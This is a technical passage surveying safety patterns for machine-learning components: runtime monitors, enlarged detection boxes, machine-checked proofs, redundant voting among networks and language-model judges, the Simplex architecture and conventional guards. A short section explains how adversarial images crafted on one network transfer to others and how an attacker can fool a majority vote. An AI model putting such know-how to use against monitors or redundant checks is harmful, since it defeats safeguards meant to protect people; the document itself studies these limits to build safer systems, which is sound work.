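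Engineers can write rules like this in a formal language and let software turn them into monitors. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues did this for aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024). In one of their simplest examples, the monitor checks every second whether the average altitude over the last minute exceeds 300, and alerts the operator if it does. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA Langley drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A tool also proved that the monitors' C code correctly implemented the rules, but people still have to choose the right rules. Baumeister and colleagues refined theirs by running the monitors on log files before integrating them into the aircraft.

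A battery-charge estimator is harder to check because no sensor measures charge directly. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) studies a neural network that estimates charge from voltage, current and temperature. It proposes a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates and so prevent thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself faster than it can lose the heat. Suppose the network reports 70% when the battery is nearly full. A charger that relies on this figure will overcharge the battery, but the voltage will rise past its limit, and the monitor can intervene. Engineers can set that limit without knowing the true charge, because it is based on the hazard rather than the accuracy of the estimate.

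For the same reason, many wrong estimates pass the check. An estimate of 55% when the true charge is 40% may not violate any limit on voltage or temperature. Skoglund and colleagues assign several such faults to the AI part of the system, including estimates that have a constant offset, stick at a plausible value or oscillate. A designer could catch some of these by extending the monitor. A battery that supplies a large current loses charge at a predictable rate, so an estimate that hasn't moved for five minutes must be wrong. But each addition makes the monitor more like a second charge estimator. As long as the monitor can't handle every failure mode, the network must still meet some of the safety requirements.

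The study also tested how the network responds to faulty sensors by fixing a single bit of one input at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The study cites this as a reason for the monitor to detect faulty inputs, but how well it works has not yet been tested. The monitor also relies on voltage, so a bad voltage signal could cause errors in both the monitor and the network unless the monitor has its own voltage sensor.

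With an object detector, engineers can correct for some errors without detecting them. The detector draws a box around each object, and if the box may be slightly off, the system can enlarge it before passing it to the planner. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved how much enlargement is enough. They measure accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area that the two cover together. If this ratio is always at least α, then multiplying the width and height of the predicted box by

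k = (2 − α) / α

while keeping its centre fixed will always cover the true box.

The formula comes from the worst case. Suppose a car's true box is 200 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the right height but covers only the left 100 pixels, so the ratio is 0.5. The centre of the predicted box is 150 pixels from the car's right edge, so half its width has to grow from 50 pixels to 150. That is a factor of 3, which matches the formula for α = 0.5. No other box with at least this much overlap needs a larger factor.

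A factor of 3 in both directions makes the box nine times as large, which may leave the planner little free road. Most boxes need much less enlargement. On a small set of images from a driving simulator, Schuster and colleagues found that with α at 0.5, detected cars needed a width factor of 1.08 on average and 2.26 at most. If the detector is accurate enough to justify α = 0.9, the proven factor falls to 1.22. The planner's own safety margin can also replace some of the enlargement, but it saves little for large vehicles. With a margin of 50 centimetres on each side, the factor for the longest car that German law allows drops only from 3 to 2.87.

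The proof depends on α, and the system cannot check α during a drive because it doesn't have the true box. If the detector misses an object, there is no box to enlarge, and Schuster and colleagues left that problem to later work. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, considered the method for aircraft and concluded that it needs combining with other patterns, such as a second detection channel with different sensors. They add that false detections can be dangerous too, since an aircraft may manoeuvre to avoid something that isn't there.

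There may be no adequate rule for free text. Suppose a language model summarises a patient's record for a doctor. A program can check the summary's length and format, and whether every dose in it also appears in the record. That would catch an invented dose but not a real dose listed beside the wrong drug, and it could not establish whether an omitted allergy was important. Voting is no easier, because three good summaries will differ in almost every sentence. Designers can write firmer rules when a model's output is an action, such as a payment, and many patterns for agents depend on this.

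### The dispute over range checks

Salay and Czarnecki assessed the error-detection methods in ISO 26262 and judged that machine learning does not affect range checks. Serban considers range checks on deep learning outputs impossible and criticised Salay and Czarnecki for treating output checks as feasible.

The two positions are closer than this suggests. Salay and Czarnecki judge that plausibility checks and external monitors can check only what the partial specification covers, and they don't claim that engineers can tell right outputs from wrong ones in general. Serban cites research showing that small changes to a network's input are very hard to detect. That is a good argument against relying on input checks, but an output check doesn't have to detect the change. If someone alters a camera image so that a high-flying drone's detector reports a bird, the altimeter check that Serban proposes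 will still reject that output.

Neither claim holds for all the cases above. The drone and the battery show that range checks can put useful limits on some learned components. But an object detector can pass its range checks, with every box inside the image and every score between 0 and 1, while missing every pedestrian in view. Fenn and colleagues write that in aviation, simple range checking may be necessary but may not be enough to show that an output is safe in its context, and that the difficulty lies in defining a safe output. This is easiest when the hazard shows up in something that a conventional sensor can measure, such as position, voltage or temperature. A monitor would generally need some perception of its own to detect a missed pedestrian.

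### Large outputs that are easy to check

The size of the output space is a poor guide to how hard an output is to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even if each line had only two possible versions, there would be about 10^5,100,000 possible texts of that length, far more than there are possible 224 × 224 images.

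The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 23 years just to read it. Lean's checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from what came before by fixed rules. The amount of work depends on the length of that one proof, not on how many other texts the model could have written.

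Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so it was very hard to find, but it was easy to check once written in Lean. Many other tasks are also hard to do but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a computer a very long time, but multiplying them together to check the answer takes a moment. For such tasks, the system can reject every output that fails the check, so the network's mistakes waste time but do no harm. The pedestrian detector has only two possible outputs, but the only general way to confirm either one is to examine the scene again, which is the detector's own task. With free text, the number of possible outputs is often very large, and each one is hard to check.

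Even a proof checker such as Lean can establish only that a proof proves the theorem as stated, not that the theorem is the one people wanted. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known series at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly ½. If someone mistakenly wrote the statement to cover only zeros with a real part greater than 1, it would be trivially true, because there are no such zeros, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes only a few lines however long the proof is, but nobody knows how to write the corresponding lines for "there is a pedestrian in this image".

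## Whether redundant components fail independently

Redundancy is attractive for components such as pedestrian detectors because voting doesn't require knowing the correct output. Voting helps only if the channels are rarely wrong on the same input, which engineers had reason to doubt long before deep learning.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of three channels gives a wrong output once in a thousand demands, so p = 10⁻³, and the voter needs two channels to agree. The vote can fail if exactly two channels are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. If the channels fail independently, the probability is

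3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Three channels are then more than 300 times as reliable as one. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures, say a tenth, affect all three channels at once, and the rest are still independent. The probability becomes about

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² ≈ 10⁻⁴ + 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

Shared failures account for almost the whole sum. Adding channels shrinks only the second term, so a vote with β = 0.1 can never be more than ten times as reliable as a single channel.

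Channels can share failures even if the teams that built them never met. Eckhardt and Lee gave the standard explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x, so that the average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate p. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

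E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. This equals p² only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others, so p is again 10⁻³. On a hard input, at least two of three programs fail with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028. The vote therefore fails on 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of all inputs, about ninety times the rate given by the formula for independent channels.

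In this example, the correlation between the failures of any two channels is about 0.1 (0 means independent, 1 means they always fail together), the same as in the example with shared failures. Yet with three channels, the vote fails almost three times as often from hard inputs as from shared failures. With nine channels, it fails more often from shared failures. Their failure rate is still 10⁻⁴, while the rate from hard inputs falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁶, because each program is right on 90% of the hard inputs and a majority of the nine rarely fails on the same one.

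According to *Odds Law* (2026), as the number of voters grows, the failure rate of the vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) considers an AI agent that fails on 5.5% of ledger transactions, with a correlation of 0.12 between repeated attempts. If the correlation comes from failures common to all attempts, a vote over even a very large number of attempts fails 0.7% of the time, but other failure patterns with the same correlation could raise this to 3.1%. Knowing only how often pairs of channels fail together is therefore not enough to calculate how often the vote will fail.

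### Knight and Leveson's programs

Each of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, tested fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the programs from one specification and were told not to discuss them. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a reference program.

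Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was correct on 99%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such inputs.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees as well as when it is 180. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same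 mistakes as others.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several former students objected to the experiment's small problem, its limited acceptance testing and what Avizienis called a casual programming process. In their own project, which followed stricter rules, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a voter compares outputs, and that faults that look unrelated in the code can still cause failures on the same input. The critics had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested this with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected independence.

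Another objection was that a vote produces a wrong output only if the wrong versions agree, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions failed in any way. They replied that a system with no output has also failed. That is true of a function that must keep running, but it is less convincing for the A310's flaps, where a disagreement led to a safe stop.

N-version programming reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but by far less than a designer who assumed independent failures would have claimed. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for voting groups of three, about 17 times lower. Had the programs failed independently, the rate for groups would have been roughly 600 times lower than for single programs.

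### What trained networks have in common

Programmers who work separately may share a specification and a similar education, but teams that train networks often share much more, including public datasets, a few popular architectures and sometimes the same pre-trained weights. As Serban argued, the second channel for a task such as object recognition also usually has to be another network.

Gaps in the training data make some inputs hard for every network. If three detectors learned from datasets without electric scooters, all three will probably classify scooter riders as pedestrians. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is the probability that a randomly chosen detector fails on a given input. For these images θ is close to 1, so adding a fourth or fifth detector trained on similar data won't help.

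Adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another too. In the simplified network described earlier, with weights of magnitude 0.01, changing every image value by one brightness level raised the score for the wrong class by 5.9. Suppose an attacker works out the changes from network A and then gives the altered image to network B, whose weights also have a magnitude of 0.01. If the weights of A and B have the same sign for a fraction a of the values, B's score rises by

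(2a − 1) × 5.9.

For unrelated networks a is about 0.5, and the attack has almost no effect. At a = 0.6 the score rises by 1.2, nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise. Networks that learned the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features, so some agreement is likely. An attacker who has copies of all the channels can also search directly for an image that fools a majority of them. The vote's failure rate in ordinary driving is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker chooses the input.

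### Redundant object detectors

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how far the errors of different detectors overlap. They drove a car through a simulated town, recorded 2,000 images from its central camera and ran seven detectors on them. For each combination of detectors, they calculated the share of objects that at least one detector handled correctly and the share that all of them did, averaging both over the images. False detections count as objects, so a detector can also be wrong by reporting something that isn't there. The system's reliability must lie between these two shares under any voting rule.

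These shares also allow a comparison with independent detectors. The two detectors' error rates add up to the share of inputs on which at least one is wrong plus the share on which both are. If the errors were independent, the share on which both are wrong would equal the product of the error rates. For a given sum, that product is largest when the two rates are equal.

| Pair of detectors | At least one wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent, at most |
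|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 25.0% | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 27.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 32.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The two YOLO detectors were wrong together almost four times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, the factor was still about 1.8. Using different architectures reduced the overlap, though all the detectors were neural networks processing the same images.

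Adding detectors did not reliably improve the vote's result. Nagao and Machida scored it by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false detections. The best single detector scored 0.588. Four detectors scored 0.609 when the system kept every object that at least half of them reported. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score to 0.559, and requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.410. For pedestrian detection, a designer might prefer to keep any object that even one detector reports, and accept more braking for objects that aren't there.

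Nagao and Machida also ran a single detector on images from five cameras. The share of objects it got right from at least one camera rose from 81% to 90%, but the majority vote's score fell from 0.522 to 0.374. Part of that fall comes from the test, which scored every camera against what was visible from the central one. There is more reason to expect different errors from sensors that work on different principles, such as the camera and LIDAR in Serban's model, than from five similar cameras.

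### Language models that make the same mistakes

When two redundant channels are both wrong, a voter can detect the problem only if their answers differ, but language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

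Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Replacing three mediocre models with three excellent ones will reduce errors, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors may get past the voter.

A benchmark of Colombian law shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, so the vote made about 48 mistakes and the best model 29. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

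The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, but the models' average accuracy was only about 75%. A vote among fifteen independent models of that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. Some of the shared errors came from the test, because several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models didn't have or on a court ruling later than their training data, and one contained a mistake. But deployed systems also receive questions with missing documents, and voting can't distinguish these from questions that the models can answer.

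A vote that returns one of its members' answers is wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong (a different quantity from the β above). The accuracy of any such vote is therefore at most 1 − β. The same limit applies to a router, which picks one model to answer each question. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 questions (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

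This was more than the usual statistical model of correlated errors predicts. That model gives each AI system a normally distributed score for every question, with correlations between the scores, and counts an error when the score is too low. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the lowest error rate that a vote can reach under it, however many systems take part:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

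where α is the accuracy of each system, ρ is the correlation between the scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the error rate can't fall below 3.5%. Chen fitted a model of this kind to every pair among the 67 and found that it predicted a joint failure on only 2.3% of the mathematics questions, less than half the measured share. As in the examples with hard inputs and shared failures, the correlations between pairs did not determine how often all the channels would fail.

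### Panels of model judges

Developers also use language models to judge outputs, often in panels that vote. A common measure of how much independent evidence such a panel provides is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand judges are worth only about ten independent ones.

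*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, the best single judge on 71.8%, and a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never be wrong. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

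This is a severe test because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. On a different task, labelling products for online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations did better than each configuration alone, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family made the panel more independent than adding another prompt.

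Even a change of family may achieve little if the judges are inaccurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what happens when two models check the same claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in experiments with 15 models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both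 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

### What redundancy still achieves

The strongest recent evidence for redundancy comes from a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. The networks replaced the programmers, so the redundant channels were still conventional software.

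The programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of them, including programs by different agents and in different languages, contained the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

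Voting still reduced failures, with single programs failing 387 times on average and groups of three failing 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

One very poor program skews the averages. It failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program, and any two good programs outvote it. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so voting removed far fewer of the failures that the other programs shared. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Voting does protect a designer who can't tell in advance which program is the poor one, but it protects more against an unlucky choice than against common mistakes.

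In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains over a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, and no combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone.

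That last result is less encouraging than the overall gain because safety engineers may care more about edge cases than about the average. Both experiments still support using different models if a designer has already decided on redundancy. In Chen's results, too, an ensemble of different models beat repeated samples from one model when their quality was matched. The designer should also compare the vote with the best single channel and measure how often a majority of channels fail together.

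Even more elaborate methods of reaching agreement need components that fail independently. Byzantine fault tolerance is a family of methods from distributed computing that keep a group of computers in agreement even if some send wrong or contradictory messages. In its classic form, 3f + 1 computers can tolerate f faulty ones, so tolerating one fault takes four computers. These methods can protect a system of AI components when one crashes or an attacker takes it over. But if a misleading question causes three out of four models to give the same wrong answer, the group has more faults than it can tolerate, and the protocol can deliver that answer without detecting any fault.

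### Voting when several answers are right

Deciding whether two outputs agree was already difficult when the outputs were numbers. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, programs that computed the same quantity in a different order produced slightly different results, so some appeared to have failed. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment, some programs failed because they applied a limited-precision comparison to a different but mathematically equivalent angle.

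A voting system has to match bounding boxes before it can count votes. Nagao and Machida treated two boxes as the same object if they had the same label and an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Under this rule, one box can match two others that do not match each other. For example, three boxes of equal height might each be 200 pixels wide, with the second 60 pixels to the right of the first and the third another 60 pixels to the right. Neighbouring boxes match because their ratio is 140/260, or 0.54, but the first and third do not because theirs is 80/320, or 0.25. The designer has to decide whether the detectors have found one object or two, and the result of the vote depends on that decision.

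Correct free-text answers may have no words in common. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to phrase an answer, and each of three correct models picks one at random. The probability that all three phrasings differ is 0.9 × 0.8, so a voter that requires identical text would find no majority 72% of the time, even though every model was right. Accepting similar wording instead would be unsafe, because "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by only one character.

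Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing tasks with a single correct output. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems because they allowed several correct outputs. Manrique and colleagues could count votes on their multiple-choice questions, but for 737 questions with free-text answers they had to compare each answer with an expert's, mainly using other language models as judges. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on those questions, although the best model on the multiple-choice questions answered 90.5% of them correctly.

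Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, because if 67 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly guess correctly. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the options, all the models that took part failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

A system can use a language model to group answers by meaning before it counts them. This model becomes part of the voter, which the reliability formulas treat as never failing, and it may misread an answer for the same reason the other models wrote it. A safer approach is to vote on something with a fixed form. Three models can explain a diagnosis in their own words but choose its code from a list. Even if three database queries differ in every line, the system can run them on a copy of the data and compare the rows they return. Identical rows don't prove that two queries will always agree, but a query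 that includes pending customers will return different rows from one that excludes them if the copy contains any.

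## Whether a simple monitor can guard a complex component

A designer can accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and leave safety to a much simpler monitor, instead of relying on complex components to correct one another by voting. This is the strongest reply to the claim that classic patterns don't carry over to deep learning. The monitor only has to recognise a dangerous situation, not a good output, and it doesn't need a second network that makes different mistakes from the first. But it does have to be simpler and better assured than the component it checks, as the AND function on the A310 was.

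### How the Simplex architecture works

The Simplex architecture combines an unproven controller, a simple proven controller and a monitor. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. They first design the simple controller, then work out the set of states from which it can still bring the machine back to safety. While the machine's state is inside this set, the unproven controller may issue any command. When the state reaches the edge of the set, the monitor switches control to the simple controller.

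The monitor therefore checks whether the machine can still recover, not whether the network's command was right. If a strange command leaves the machine able to recover, the monitor does nothing. Engineers can also replace the network without redesigning the monitor, since the recoverable states depend only on the machine and the simple controller.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applies the method to a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end. The state x contains the arm and pole angles and their rates of change. Nobody can calculate the exact set of states from which the simple controller can recover, so the researchers used the largest ellipsoid they could fit inside that set. A matrix P describes the ellipsoid's shape, and the monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx. If the index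 is below 1, the state is inside the ellipsoid and the simple controller can recover.

Suppose a simplified index uses only the pole's angle and speed and equals (angle/10)² + (speed/50)², in degrees and degrees per second. A pole that leans 6 degrees and isn't moving scores 0.36, so the network stays in control. If that pole is also falling at 40 degrees a second, the score is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the simple controller takes over. In the experiment, the simple controller then kept control until the index fell below 0.1. With only one threshold, the two controllers could have kept switching back and forth.

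The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the index climbed under the network's control, the simple controller brought the pole back, and the network resumed control. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could otherwise move the pole from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. The researchers left out this prediction because the system had little computing time to spare, and they never saw such a failure in their tests.

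In the same study, a network steered a small rover along a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. Instead of calculating recoverable states, the researchers defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the monitor measured with LIDAR. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second in the outer zone and 1 metre a second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person released it. The researchers tested the zones by driving the rover towards an obstacle at its top speed of about 3 metres a second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one LIDAR cycle of 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover then weaved along the corridor, but the monitor slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall, and it finished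 the course without a collision.

These were easy cases in some respects. The pendulum's network had only 769 parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that balancing a pole doesn't require a neural network. The corridor's side zones were smaller than a cautious designer would want, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops. More importantly, ordinary sensors could measure both hazards directly, as an angle or a distance.

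Aviation engineers call the general method runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM International describes it in F3269, its guidance on bounding the behaviour of complex functions in aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition, which covers unmanned aircraft, as an endorsement of guarding AI with conventional components.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby base their approach to AI safety on this idea, and the 2025 revision of their report sets it out. Engineers can assure conventional software because they understand how it works, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding infeasible for most learned components. They therefore aim to "minimize trust in AI and ML elements" and surround them with simpler systems, ending with conventionally engineered guards, their usual word for monitors. They call this the dependability perspective and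 contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them, based on how much credit a safety case gives the learned component.

They argue that very strong claims are possible if a guard is probably free of faults. This avoids a problem that redundant networks have. Networks tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates, but a guard with no faults doesn't fail on any input, hard or easy. Let f be the probability that the network does something dangerous on a given demand, and let q be the probability that the guard contains a fault. Even if a faulty guard failed every time the network did, the probability of both failing would be no more than

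f × q.

If the network is dangerous once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% confident that the guard has no faults, they can multiply 1 in 1,000 by the 1% chance of a fault to estimate that the whole system is dangerous once in 100,000 demands. They can multiply the two because whether the guard contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. But "no faults" only means that the guard meets its requirements, so even a fault-free guard offers no protection against a hazard that the requirements leave out.

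Bloomfield and Rushby divide the learned part of systems such as self-driving cars into a perception system and an action system. The perception system builds a model of the surroundings, including the road, other vehicles and pedestrians, and the action system uses the model to plan what to do. Conventional software can check a planned action against the laws of physics, but the check also requires information about what is on the road. Their main distinction is therefore whether a system's guards depend on AI. A system is "assuredly guarded" if its guards are assured and use no AI, either to perceive or to act. The airspace check on a drone belongs in this category because a conventional navigation system supplies the position. A system is "unassuredly guarded" if its guards depend on AI, which they usually need for perception.

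Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated AI perception if it ran on an isolated track instead of a road shared with cars and pedestrians.

### A guard with the wrong picture of the road

Most cars have to share the road, so a guard needs information about the car's surroundings. The main objection to guards is that this information can be wrong. Suppose a guard checks every planned manoeuvre against the car's braking distance, and its code has no faults. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the guard calculates that the road is clear and approves the manoeuvre. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that several published safety functions for self-driving cars have this weakness. One of them, REDriver, checks planned paths against Chinese traffic laws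 but uses the same model of the surroundings as the system it checks.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how such a model can go wrong even when the sensors detect the person. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce its record of how the system classified the woman.

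| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | LIDAR | Other |
| 4.2 | LIDAR | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | LIDAR | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | LIDAR | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | LIDAR | Unknown |
| 1.2 | LIDAR | Bicycle |

The system combined its cameras, radars and LIDAR by prioritizing one and then another, which added to the changes. As a result, the object-tracking software never established a path for the pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported the NTSB's findings that the system failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane and was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

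Suppose this car had also had a faultless guard on its planned actions. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have been 52 metres away, far enough to stop. But the guard would have received its list of objects from the same perception system. The list would have contained a bicycle with no predicted path into the car's lane, so the guard would not have braked. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have been only 24 metres away, too close to stop in time.

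The car did have a separate system that might have acted as a guard. Its manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted it with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Heavy Duty Trucking reported that both were switched off while Uber's software was driving. Perception was only part of the cause. According to Nation Thailand, the NTSB said the probable cause was the visually distracted backup driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that Uber's way of combining sensors was particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

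### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging these parts. In the table, an "action guard" is conventional software that checks planned actions against an AI-built model of the surroundings. A "backup guard" is conventional and assured, and detects danger without AI.

| | Arrangement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI action, no guard | Not assured | Everything depends on the AI |
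| 2 | As 1, with a backup guard | Assured | The backup guard doesn't depend on AI |
| 3 | As 1, with an action guard | Not assured | The guard shares any error in the model |
| 4 | As 1, with both guards | Assured | The backup guard provides the assurance, and the action guard reduces demands on it |
| 5 | As 3, but the action guard has its own AI perception | Not assured | There are two models, and neither is assured |
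| 6 | As 3, but two different AI perception systems build one shared model | Weakly assured | Diversity gives some confidence in the model |
| 7 | As 6, with a backup guard | Assured | As 4, with a better model for the action guard |
| 8 | As 7, with several backup guards and an assured detector that selects one for the situation | Assured | Each guard has a narrower task |

Every architecture that Bloomfield and Rushby count as assured contains a backup guard. A system that is not assured may still behave well, but engineers cannot guarantee that it will. As a rough guide, they associate weak assurance with failure rates of about one in a thousand and strong assurance with about one in a billion.

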